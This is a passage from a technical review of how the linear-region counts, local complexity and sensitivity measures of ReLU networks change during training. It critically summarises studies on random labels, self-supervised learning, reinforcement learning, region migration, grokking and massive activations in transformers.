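| 5,000 | 1,151 | 796 | 289 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 838 | 41 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

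At epoch 10, every count is below its starting value, much like the early dip on MNIST. By the end of training, the count is well above its initial value in the runs with up to 2,000 training points. It is highest with 500 points, at more than eight regions per training point. With 10,000 points, the network ends with 96% fewer regions than it had at the start.

The difference in region counts remains when the networks have had a similar number of updates, so the extra updates per epoch that come with more points do not fully explain it. Qi and colleagues used batches of 32 points, so an epoch takes 7 updates with 200 points and 313 with 10,000. The network trained on 200 points had 2,436 regions after 350,000 updates, while the one trained on 10,000 points had 44 after 313,000.

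At epoch 0, the standard deviation across the five runs is at most 3 regions in every row, which is suspiciously small. The initial counts would probably have differed by much more if each run had drawn fresh random weights. The runs may have shared nearly the same initial weights, in which case the reported spreads understate how much the results depend on the starting point.

Qi and colleagues also varied the training recipe for 5,000 points and counted again at epoch 10,000. The standard recipe gave 452 regions. Xavier initialisation, a different rule for the size of the initial weights, gave 579, and replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave 962. They describe all three as collapsed, but that description fits SGD poorly because its count is only about 16% below the starting value and more than twice the standard recipe's count. SGD may have moved the weights less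 in the same number of epochs.

Adding a direct connection from the first hidden layer to the third did not prevent the collapse. With 10,000 points, these networks ended with 48, 115 and 98 regions for 16, 32 and 64 units per layer, respectively.

In three dimensions the results are less uniform. Qi and colleagues trained two sizes of network for 100 epochs on random points in a cube, again with random labels:

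| Training points | Three layers of 16 units (868 regions at the start) | Three layers of 32 units (about 12,657 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,281 | 12,209 |
| 30,000 | 1,160 | 11,879 |
| 50,000 | 965 | 8,579 |
| 70,000 | 695 | 7,658 |
| 100,000 | 608 | 6,163 |

More points meant fewer regions at both sizes, but the smaller network still gained regions with up to 50,000 points. None of these networks came close to the near-total collapse in two dimensions.

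### A harder task or a failure to fit?

Qi and colleagues call the fall in region counts "expressivity saturation" and link it to the complexity of the task. The counts may instead have fallen because training failed. These explanations are hard to separate here because the network had the most trouble fitting the tasks with the most points.

Some of the evidence suggests that the network fails to fit larger training sets. Qi and Wei, who had run an earlier version of the two-dimensional experiment with very similar counts, report that accuracy began to drop at 2,000 points and that the network fails to fit its input beyond some critical number of samples. In the newer study, the network trained on 10,000 points did not form a usable boundary between the two classes.

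A rough parameter count fits this reading. A network with two inputs, three layers of 32 units and two outputs has 2,274 weights and biases, and the collapse appears between 2,000 and 5,000 points, about where the labels begin to outnumber the parameters. If a network cannot memorise random labels, a safe way to keep its loss low is to predict 50% for both classes everywhere. That constant function has one region, and a count of 41 is not far from that. This explanation is an inference that Qi and colleagues did not test.

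The three-dimensional results show that a failure to fit the labels doesn't always reduce the number of regions, at least within 100 epochs. The network with layers of 16 units has only about 640 parameters, so it almost certainly could not memorise 10,000 random labels, yet its region count rose by 48%. This result also counts against Qi and Wei's explanation that the input had become too complex for the network's capacity. If that were the cause, the smaller network should have lost regions first.

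One possible mechanism is that units switch off for every input in the domain. Such a unit adds no boundaries. It also receives no gradient, because ReLU is flat below zero, so its own weights stop changing. Counting these units at each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

The comparison is cleaner on tasks that the network can learn. Qi and colleagues used two standard artificial datasets of 1,000 points each. One has two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons, and the other has five classes arranged in nested rings.

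| Network | Half-moons, epoch 0 | Half-moons, epoch 100 | Rings, epoch 0 | Rings, epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 16 | 206 | 467 | 207 | 436 |
| Three layers of 32 | 1,151 | 1,725 | 1,154 | 2,505 |
| Three layers of 64 | 4,112 | 7,082 | 4,113 | 8,579 |

Every region count rose during training, by between 50% and 127%. The two wider networks ended with more regions on the five-class task, as one would expect if a more complex function needs more pieces, but the narrowest ended with slightly fewer. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but nothing in them suggests that a harder task lowers the count when the network succeeds at it.

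A high count does not guarantee a good network, either. In the two-dimensional tables above, among networks with three layers of 32 units, the one trained on 500 random labels has the largest final count, but it can do no better than chance on new points.

### Supervised and self-supervised training

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares training objectives. Self-supervised training uses no labels and typically makes the network give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. They trained the same image encoder in seven ways for 100 epochs, on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then used SplineCam to count the regions on a plane through three images from different classes.

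Three of the methods use labels. One is an ordinary classifier, and the other two, triplet loss and SupCon, pull images of the same class together and push images of different classes apart. SimCLR and MoCo use no labels, but they also push different images apart. SimSiam and BYOL only pull copies of the same image together.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions |
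|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

The training objective affects the region count. SupCon's count rose by 137% on MNIST in the first ten epochs, while the counts for SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL fell at first. At the same accuracy, about 84%, SupCon had about 7,200 regions and SimCLR had 4,297.

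Muthivhi and van Zyl's results don't support their conclusion that region measures can serve as "reliable indicators of representation quality and model performance". On MNIST, MoCo has twice as many regions as SimCLR but is 17 percentage points less accurate. SimSiam and BYOL have almost the same number of regions, but their accuracies differ by 11 points.

Over all seven methods, the rank correlation between region count and accuracy is 0.61 on MNIST and 0.64 on FashionMNIST, where 1 means the two orders agree completely. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.79 with seven networks. Most of the agreement arises because the supervised networks generally have both more regions and higher accuracy. Among the four self-supervised methods, the correlation is $-0.4$ on both datasets. The results also don't show how much the counts would change with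 another training run or another plane.

The other geometric measures do not support the claim either. The average number of edges per region is about 3.5 for every method. The average area adds little information beyond the region count, because the regions divide a window of fixed size, so their average area falls as their number rises.

The study has stronger evidence for a narrower use of region counts, detecting representation collapse early. In this failure of self-supervised training, the network gives almost the same output for every image. Muthivhi and van Zyl caused a collapse by removing a component of SimSiam that normally prevents it. By about step 150, the network had only 5% of its initial regions. The spread of its outputs, a standard warning sign, did not begin its steady decline until about step 400. The region count therefore gave an earlier warning in this one deliberately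 broken run. The evidence would be more convincing if healthy runs never showed the same drop, especially since some healthy methods also lose regions early.

### Reinforcement learning: the probe can change the sign

The same network can appear to gain or lose regions depending on which inputs researchers examine. The clearest example comes from *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022). In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a network, called a policy, to choose actions that earn more reward. In this study, the policy took in the state of a simulated robot, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, and output the robot's next movement.

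Cohan and colleagues expected training to create finer regions in the states the robot visits often, since smaller regions would allow finer control. To check, they joined the successive states of an episode with straight lines and counted how often this path, or trajectory, crossed from one region to another. They then calculated a density:

$$\rho = \frac{R}{N L}$$

$R$ is the number of crossings, $N$ the number of units and $L$ the length of the trajectory in input space. They trained 18 sizes of network, with 32 to 192 units, on four robot tasks, using five runs for each. The main results are for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner:

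| Where they counted | Change during training |
|---|---|
| A fixed trajectory taken from the fully trained policy | Density rose by about 50% |
| The trajectory the policy followed at that checkpoint | Density fell |
| Random lines through the origin | Crossings per unit stayed about constant |
| Trajectories produced by random actions | Density fell very slightly |

The first two rows describe the same networks at the same checkpoints. An untrained robot hardly moves, so its trajectory is short and crosses few boundaries. As it learns to run, the number of crossings and the length of the trajectory both grow, but the length grows faster. For instance, if the crossings tripled and the length grew sixfold, the density would halve even if the regions had not changed.

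The fixed trajectory is the better choice for testing whether the network's function has become more complex, because only the parameters vary. The current trajectory is suited to studying what the policy encounters as it acts. The fixed trajectory cannot be used to monitor a run in progress, because it can be chosen only after training, when the final policy is known.

By the end of training, region densities along the fixed, current and random-action trajectories were in the same range, so the network had not concentrated its finest regions around the states that matter most to the task. Cohan and colleagues conclude that the policies' complexity does not come mainly from a large increase in regions around their trajectories.

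The pattern also depends on how the policy learns. The main experiments used the PPO algorithm. With SAC, the density started high and dropped rapidly before rising. In networks that learned by copying a trained policy's actions, the density showed no general increase. Cohan and colleagues suggest that the initial weights may account for some of these differences. Most of their tasks involve repetitive movement, so the pattern may differ on other tasks.

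### Why counting every boundary equally fails

Region counts ignore how sharply a function bends at each boundary, which is why the nearly straight function built from the tent map has as many pieces as the zigzag. In a network with one hidden layer, the size of each bend is easy to read off:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

When the input crosses the boundary of unit $i$, the gradient of $f$ changes by $a_i w_i$. The boundary adds the same number of regions whether $a_i$ is 10 or 0.001.

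Replacing one unit with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original outgoing weight and a slightly different bias, turns one sharp bend into ten small bends close together. The function is almost the same, but it has ten boundaries instead of one. Wide networks may do something similar when many units together compute roughly what one unit could, which would raise the region count without making the function much more complex.

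Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether this matters in practice. For comparison, they introduced a measure called absolute deviation, which says how far the function strays from a straight line between two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$:

$$D = \lVert x_1 - x_0 \rVert \int_0^1 \big| f(x_0 + t(x_1 - x_0)) - a(t) \big| \, dt, \qquad a(t) = f(x_0) + t\,\big(f(x_1) - f(x_0)\big)$$

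If the function is affine between the two inputs, $D$ is zero. A network that sorts images into ten classes has ten outputs, so the overall measure is the Euclidean length of the list of ten $D$ values, one for each output.

For the tent map $T$ on the interval from 0 to 1, $T(T(T(x)))$ has eight linear pieces. It starts and ends at zero, so its deviation from the line joining its endpoints is the area under the zigzag, which is 0.5. The function $x + 0.001\,T(T(T(x)))$ also has eight pieces, but it is nearly straight and its deviation is only 0.0005.

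Absolute deviation has limitations too. The single tent $T(x)$ also has a deviation of 0.5, so the measure does not distinguish two large pieces from eight. It also doubles if all the outputs double, although the network would still choose the same class for each image. Gamba and colleagues offer it as a check on region counts, not as a new measure of generalisation.

The researchers trained VGG8 and ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. To stay near realistic inputs, they took 1,024 training images and made copies of each, shifted by a few pixels to points around a circle. They joined each image's copies with straight lines to form a closed path, then measured the region count and the deviation along it. Both measures require images, though not labels, so neither can be computed from the network's parameters alone.

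After training, deviation was higher on essentially every path, and the region count was higher on 79% to 100% of paths, depending on the network and the training recipe. The increase was more consistent than in the MNIST experiments along lines through the origin, but those experiments used different networks, images and paths.

Changes to the training recipe affected region count and deviation differently. Compared with training on correct labels, training with 20% of the labels wrong gave ResNet18 more regions on 95% of the paths, but did not give VGG8 more on any path. Deviation rose on every path for both networks, as expected when a network has to memorise mistakes. Training with shifted and flipped copies of the images lowered ResNet18's deviation on every path, but its region count did not fall on about 97% of them.

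Across paths within one network, the rank correlation between region count and deviation ranged only from $-0.15$ to 0.27. The number of regions on a path is therefore a poor predictor of how far the network's output departs from a straight line there.

Their most important test used double descent. They trained ResNet18 networks at eight widths, from 1 to 64 channels in the first layer, on data with 20% of the labels wrong. Test error fell up to a width of 4, then rose to a peak at 16, where the network first fitted every training label, and fell again in wider networks. The region count rose with each increase in width. Deviation rose to a peak at width 16 and then fell, as test error did.

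Deviation does not fully match test error. The narrowest networks had low deviation because they had not fitted the data, but their test error was high. Low deviation could therefore mean that a network has learned a smooth solution or that it has learned very little. Telling these apart requires the training error, which requires labels. From width 4 upwards, however, deviation followed both the rise and the second fall in test error, which a count that only increases cannot do.

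Some regions can be removed after training. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, developed a method for engineers who use a trained network inside a larger optimisation problem, where extra regions slow the search for a solution. They find units that are almost always on or almost always off and shift their biases so that the units stop switching. They also merge units that tend to switch together, and adjust the network to compensate for the error.

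In a chemical-plant design problem, networks with fewer regions cut computing time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions stayed within 1% of the reference. This shows directly that a trained network can have many regions that its predictions hardly depend on. The networks were small stand-ins for models of chemical processes, so the result is weak evidence about image classifiers.

### What the counts can follow

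The weakest of the four claims about following training is that a measure changes over epochs, and region counts satisfy it. Counts on a plane or in a square often change a great deal, though counts on lines through the origin hardly change.

The relation between region counts and training loss depends on the task and the stage of training. On the half-moons and rings, the counts generally rose as the networks learned, with some reversals. On MNIST, they dipped early in training, when a network usually improves fastest. With 10,000 random labels, they collapsed. Without access to the loss, an observer cannot tell from a falling count whether the network is in an ordinary early phase or can no longer fit its data.

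These studies mostly don't test whether the region count follows test loss within a training run. Random labels leave nothing to generalise, and Hanin and Rolnick's networks reached high test accuracy without a late reversal for the count to match. Gamba and colleagues compared finished networks of different widths and stopped training after 400 epochs to avoid double descent over training time. Their result therefore applies to ranking finished networks, not to whether either measure would follow test error from epoch to epoch.

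Most of the evidence is against using region counts to rank finished networks. Ranking by region count put ResNet18 networks of different widths in the wrong order over part of the range, and put MoCo and SimCLR in the wrong order on both image datasets. A near-total loss of regions is more informative, because a network with very few regions can compute only a simple function. Detecting such a loss requires comparing the count with one from an earlier checkpoint or a freshly initialised copy of the same architecture, measured on the same line, plane or domain.

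## Density of regions near the data

Region counts over a plane or a square give equal weight to areas where a network will never receive inputs. Local complexity is the density of region boundaries near chosen inputs, such as the training images. Measuring it requires real inputs but no labels. Some of its largest changes come late in training, after the network has fitted its training data.

### Counting the boundaries around one input

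Humayun and colleagues build a small frame of points around an input $x$. They draw $P$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_P$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and step a distance $r$ both ways along each:

$$V = \{\, x \pm r v_p : p = 1, \dots, P \,\}$$

The neighbourhood is the convex hull of these $2P$ corners, which in two dimensions is a diamond. The method sends all the corners through the network and counts the units, in all layers, whose pre-activation is positive at some corners and negative at others. The boundary of each such unit crosses the neighbourhood. This count is the local complexity at $x$, and the published curves average it over about a thousand inputs or more.

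For example, suppose $x = (1, 1)$, $r = 0.5$ and the directions lie along the two axes. The network has two first-layer units, $a$ and $b$, and a second-layer unit $c$ that receives their outputs $h_a$ and $h_b$.

| Unit | Pre-activation | (1.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) | Crosses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $x_1 - 0.8$ | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| $b$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
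| $c$ | $h_b - h_a - 1$ | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 | Yes |

The local complexity is 2. With $r = 0.1$, no unit changes sign between corners, and it is 0.

For first-layer units the check is exact, because a straight boundary through the diamond always separates some corners from others. In deeper layers a boundary can bend and lie entirely inside the diamond. For example, a second-layer unit with pre-activation $0.2 - |x_1 - 1| - |x_2 - 1|$ is on at the centre and off at all four corners, so the method misses it. Every unit the method counts does switch inside the diamond, because a pre-activation with different signs at two corners must cross zero somewhere between them. The count is therefore a lower bound on the number of units that switch inside the neighbourhood.

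An older method, from *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020), gives an upper bound on the number of activation regions that meet a ball in input space. It calculates, layer by layer, how far each pre-activation could move while the input stays inside the ball. If $C$ pre-activations might change sign, the ball meets at most $2^C$ regions.

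Humayun and colleagues compared their approximate region count with exact counts from SplineCam near 500 training images, at 20 checkpoints of a network trained on MNIST. The two counts fell, rose and fell together. For a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet dataset, computing the approximation for 1,000 images took about 28 seconds on one graphics card.

Like a count of activation regions, local complexity does not change under the rescaling symmetry, but it includes boundaries that have little or no effect on the output.

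### Two descents with an ascent between them

In most of their runs, Humayun and colleagues saw local complexity fall early in training, rise until the network had roughly fitted its training data, and then fall again. They call the second fall "region migration" because the region boundaries move away from the training and test points and collect near the decision boundary.

The regions were drawn on planes through three MNIST training images. In one network, after 95,381 training steps, two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions. Two windows of the same area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

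Zhu and colleagues had already reported that boundaries tend to move away from training points. They trained small networks for only 20 epochs to tell the digit 0 from the digit 4, so some of this movement can happen early. The later work showed that density near the data rises between an early fall and a much later one, and it identified where the boundaries end up.

The second descent coincides with a late gain in adversarial robustness (accuracy on adversarial examples), which Humayun and colleagues call delayed robustness. They made the adversarial examples from test images throughout training, mostly with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the loss.

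| Network | Data | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Four fully connected layers of 200 units | 1,000 MNIST images | Robustness began to rise, and local complexity began its second descent, at about 10,000 steps |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | Robustness began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly equalled test accuracy by 200,000 |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Robustness rose late, after a clear descent, ascent and second descent |
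| ResNet18 | Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet) | Robustness rose late, after a very high peak in local complexity |
| Transformer with 12 layers | Shakespeare, one character at a time | The second descent began before test accuracy peaked and continued as robustness rose |

Ordinary test accuracy had usually levelled off long before the network became robust. *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* (2023), a precursor of this work, found that test accuracy peaked during the first descent of local complexity on MNIST and during its ascent on CIFAR-10. Local complexity therefore changes most while test accuracy hardly moves, so it cannot be a general substitute for test accuracy.

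Generalisation and the density of regions near the data change together when generalisation comes late. Humayun and colleagues found region migration during grokking in a transformer that learned modular addition and in an MNIST network whose initial weights they had multiplied by eight. They report that the second descent in density always came before the delayed gain in test accuracy or robustness.

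The MNIST case is weak evidence about generalisation. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with initial weights multiplied by six and 1,000 training images. Before test accuracy rose, a freshly fitted linear classifier could extract less and less from the features in the last hidden layer. The network ended at only about 80% test accuracy. With ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the original setup had damaged the network, which then partly recovered. They judge grokking on modular addition to be genuine, so this objection does not apply to that example.

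Region migration also happens when a network can only memorise its training data. In networks trained on MNIST images with random labels, the second descent still occurred. Adding more training images delayed it, whereas with correct labels more images made it occur sooner. This descent therefore does not show that a network has learned a rule that works on new inputs.

The paper's own results include a large exception to its title's claim that deep networks "always" grok. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers, shifts and rescales each unit's pre-activations using averages over the current batch. This keeps the boundaries close to the training data. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity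 kept rising.

Nobody has fully explained why the boundaries move so late in training. It makes sense for a classifier to bend where the class changes, but that would be just as useful earlier. All of these experiments used the Adam optimiser.

### How much depends on the settings

Whether a phase appears can depend on the radius of the neighbourhood. In the shallowest of the fully connected MNIST networks, Humayun and colleagues saw the second descent with a large neighbourhood but not with a small one. Some boundaries had apparently stayed very close to the training images while others farther out had moved away. In other networks, the curves had similar shapes at every radius they tried.

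When the radius is large, each layer bends and stretches the frame, so in a deep network the corners may reveal little about what lies between them. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large radii but stayed limited for $r \le 0.014$. The usual settings were $r = 0.005$ and $P = 25$ directions, with $r = 0.0001$ for the ResNet18 on Imagenette. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so 25 directions are a small sample, but tests on random networks suggested that using more adds little.

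Chou and colleagues object that the measure is sensitive to settings researchers must tune for each architecture. This matters most when comparing networks, because a value of 40 at one radius cannot be compared with a value of 60 at another. Even at the same radius, wider networks start with higher values because they have more units to count. The objection is weaker for a curve from one network with fixed settings, as long as the curve has the same shape at other radii.

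Their other objection is that local complexity applies only to networks with piecewise linear activation functions. Many transformers use GELU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth, so they have no linear regions. Humayun and colleagues applied the same procedure to GELU networks and got similar curves. In these networks, the procedure counts units whose pre-activation changes sign. That count is still a sensible sign of nonlinearity because GELU curves most near zero, but it is no longer a count of region boundaries.

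### A version with theorems

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a similar quantity in a form that allows proofs. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every bias and ask how much boundary to expect near an input:

$$f(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{size of the boundaries inside } B_\epsilon(x)\big]}{\text{volume of } B_\epsilon(x)}, \qquad \text{LC} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[f(x)]$$

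Here $B_\epsilon(x)$ is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, and $p$ is the distribution of the input data. "Size" means the number of breakpoints for a network with one input, length for two inputs and area for three. The noise makes the measure less sensitive to the exact position of each boundary.

They show that each unit contributes the steepness of its incoming signal times the probability density of its noisy threshold at the signal's current value. A unit thus adds most when it is close to switching and its signal changes quickly. For the one-unit network $v \max(0, wx - \beta)$, the density is

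$$f(x) = |w|\,\rho(wx)$$

where $\rho$ is the bell curve with mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $w = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the density at $x = 0.1$ is 1.08. Halving $w$ and doubling $v$ leaves the function unchanged, but the density becomes 2.42. This version therefore fails the rescaling test that the corner count passes, because the noise stays the same size while the weights change.

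One theorem connects local complexity to the number of dimensions a network keeps. The local rank of a layer, $\text{LR}_\ell$, is the average number of independent directions in which a small change to the input changes the layer's pre-activations. Up to a constant $K$, which depends on the noise, the size of the network and the steepness of its units,

$$\text{LC} \;\le\; K \sum_{\ell} \sqrt{\text{LR}_\ell}$$

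If a network compresses its inputs into a few dimensions and its units do not become steeper, its local complexity must be low. Patel and Montúfar tested this connection on networks that mapped 100 random inputs to two outputs. Over six runs, the correlation between local complexity and local rank was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth. However, two quantities that both fall late in training will correlate for that reason alone. The local rank also followed a less simple pattern on MNIST.

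Another theorem concerns robustness. Let TV, for total variation, be the average length of the output's gradient over the data, and let $C_\ell$ be the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer $\ell$. For a network with $L$ layers,

$$\frac{c\,L}{\max_\ell C_\ell}\;\text{TV} \;-\; \text{corrections} \;\le\; \text{LC}$$

where $c$ depends on the noise. If local complexity falls while the constants $C_\ell$ stay put, the gradient near the data must eventually shrink too, which makes it harder for a small change to the input to alter the output.

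The theorems assume a fully connected ReLU network with one output, data confined to a bounded part of input space, and different slopes on the two sides of every boundary. The last condition holds for almost all parameter settings. One correction accounts for units with no active path to the output, but Patel and Montúfar found essentially none of these units in wide networks.

The constants $C_\ell$ are the inequality's weak point. In networks with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images from initial weights twice the usual size, total variation and local complexity both fell as robustness rose. When the initial weights were the usual size, local complexity still fell and robustness still rose, but total variation sometimes increased. Patel and Montúfar attribute this increase to growth in the Lipschitz constants. The inequality still holds in such runs, but it doesn't explain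 the robustness. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten, for example, raises total variation tenfold but leaves the predicted classes and all the boundaries unchanged.

The theory does not yet predict when local complexity will fall. Patel and Montúfar bound it by the size of the weights, which suggests that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) should lower it, and their experiments generally agree. Humayun and colleagues also found that strong weight decay lowered the peak, but that it could delay or remove the second descent. Weight decay could have both effects if it stops the boundaries from building up near the data.

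### Massive activations in transformers

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a mechanism for region migration. Massive activations are a handful of values inside a network that grow to be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The distance from a hidden vector $h$ to the boundary of a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is

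$$\frac{|w \cdot h + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

so one enormous entry in $h$ can push the vector far from many boundaries at once. For a unit with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and no bias, the vector $(1, -1)$ is 0.2 from the boundary and $(100, -1)$ is 59.2 from it. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the large entry on to later layers.

They prove that no boundary crosses a ball of inputs if one entry of the vector is large enough, dominates the vector at every layer, and has a large enough weight in every unit. The proof covers fully connected residual networks, without the attention and normalisation layers of a real transformer.

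In experiments on a residual network, a ResNet18, vision transformers and language models, massive activations appeared as local complexity fell and robustness rose. To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the largest activations in three trained transformers and, for comparison, the same number of activations chosen at random. "Consistency" is the share of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged.

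| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
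| | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the large activations clearly raises local complexity. The evidence that they cause robustness is weaker, because removing them also severely reduces the model's accuracy, and a badly damaged model's outputs may be easier to change for other reasons. Zeroing random activations is not an equal comparison, since most activations are small and zeroing them alters the model much less. A fairer test would shrink the large activations only until accuracy begins to fall.

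The same pattern appeared during the training of the language model Pythia 1.4B, but local complexity fell and robustness rose relatively early, without the long delay seen in small image classifiers. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect that the much larger training set explains the difference. This would fit the earlier finding that region migration happens earlier when the training set contains a larger number of correctly labelled images.

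### Training points, test points and random points

Someone with only a model's weights can still compute local complexity around made-up inputs. The goal in *Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* is a statistic that depends only on a network's architecture and parameters, but the paper's experiments show how much the choice of points matters. In fully connected networks on MNIST, local complexity rose sharply around the training images but not around test images or random points, so an observer without the training images would have missed the rise. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the curves for training and test images were almost identical, so any unlabelled photographs of the same kind would have worked.

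Random points can also give a misleading picture of the second descent. On MNIST, Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity fell around both uniformly random points and real images, while the boundaries between regions gathered near the decision boundary, where there were no sampled points. From the local complexity measurements alone, the network would seem to be getting simpler everywhere. The gathering was visible only in the drawings on planes through training images.

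The density of regions around random points also depends less on what the network has to learn. When Humayun and colleagues increased the number of randomly labelled images, the ascent in density came later around training and test images, while the density curve around random points changed much less.

In untrained networks, local complexity also falls as the neighbourhood moves away from the origin. If black pixels have the value zero, an image of random noise lies farther from the origin than a mostly black handwritten digit, so their local complexity can differ before training begins. Training does not remove the difference between real and arbitrary inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that their upper bounds tended to be higher around training images than around arbitrary points, even though the boundaries were moving away from those images.

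## Sensitivity: trajectory length, Jacobians and Lipschitz constants

Sensitivity measures describe how far a network's output moves when its input moves a little. They capture how steep the function is, while region counts and local complexity capture only where its slope changes. The three main sensitivity measures depend only on the function the network computes, so the rescaling symmetry leaves them unchanged. Their weakness is that they grow with the overall size of the outputs, which can change without affecting any predicted class.

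### Three measures built from one matrix

The input-output Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. In a ReLU network it is the matrix $A$ of the affine function that the network computes around $x$, so it stays constant within a linear region. If the input changes by a small $u$, the output changes by $J(x)u$.

The first measure, trajectory length, moves the input along a curve $x(t)$ and records the length of the curve that the output traces:

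$$\text{len}(f(x)) = \int_0^1 \lVert J(x(t))\, x'(t) \rVert \, dt$$

Dividing this by the length of the input curve gives the length distortion, the average stretch along the curve.

The second measure is the size of the Jacobian at a single point. The spectral norm $\lVert J \rVert_2$ is the stretch in the most sensitive direction. The Frobenius norm $\lVert J \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, combines the stretch in all directions. If you add small random noise of variance $\epsilon$ to every input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is about $\epsilon \lVert J \rVert_F^2$.

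The third is the Lipschitz constant, the worst case over all inputs:

$$C = \sup_x \lVert J(x) \rVert_2$$

The length distortion never exceeds $C$, because no part of a curve can stretch by more than a factor of $C$. Four functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show how the measures differ from one another and from a region count. $T$ is again the tent map.

| Function | Linear pieces | Length distortion | Lipschitz constant |
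|---|---|---|---|
| $T(T(T(x)))$ | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| $x + 0.001\,T(T(T(x)))$ | 8 | 1 | 1.008 |
| $8x$ | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Flat, then a rise with slope 100 over a width of 0.01, then flat | 3 | 1 | 100 |

Sensitivity distinguishes the zigzag from the nearly straight line, which a region count cannot do. But it has the same value for the zigzag and $8x$, so it measures steepness, not nonlinearity. In the last row, the average sensitivity is small but the worst case is large because the function changes only in one narrow interval.

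### Does a curve get longer with depth?

Raghu and colleagues made trajectory length well known with a theorem about random networks. They took fully connected networks with $k$ units per layer, drew the weights with variance $\sigma_w^2/k$, and sent a curve through them. For ReLU networks, Raghu and colleagues published this lower bound on the expected length after $d$ layers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length after } d \text{ layers}] \;\ge\; O\!\left(\frac{\sigma_w \sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k+1}}\right)^{\!d} \times \text{length of the input curve}$$

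In a wide network the quantity in brackets is about $\sigma_w$, so the curve's length would grow exponentially with depth whenever $\sigma_w$ is above 1. The proof compares two neighbouring points on the curve and bounds how much the gap between them grows at each layer. To simplify the statistics, it uses only the part of the gap perpendicular to the layer's output, which is why the theorem excludes straight lines.

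The published bound is wrong by a factor of 2 per layer. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, traced the error to the last step of the proof and confirmed it with the researchers who proved the theorem. In a wide network, the quantity in brackets should be about $\sigma_w/2$. The error matters most for He initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, where $\sigma_w = \sqrt{2}$. Over 20 layers, the published bound then implies growth by a factor of about 1,000, while the corrected bound guarantees only that the length doesn't fall below about a thousandth of its initial value.

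A weak lower bound doesn't rule out growth, so Hanin and colleagues calculated the expected length itself. For a network with $n_0$ inputs, $n_L$ outputs and hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_{L-1}$ at He initialisation,

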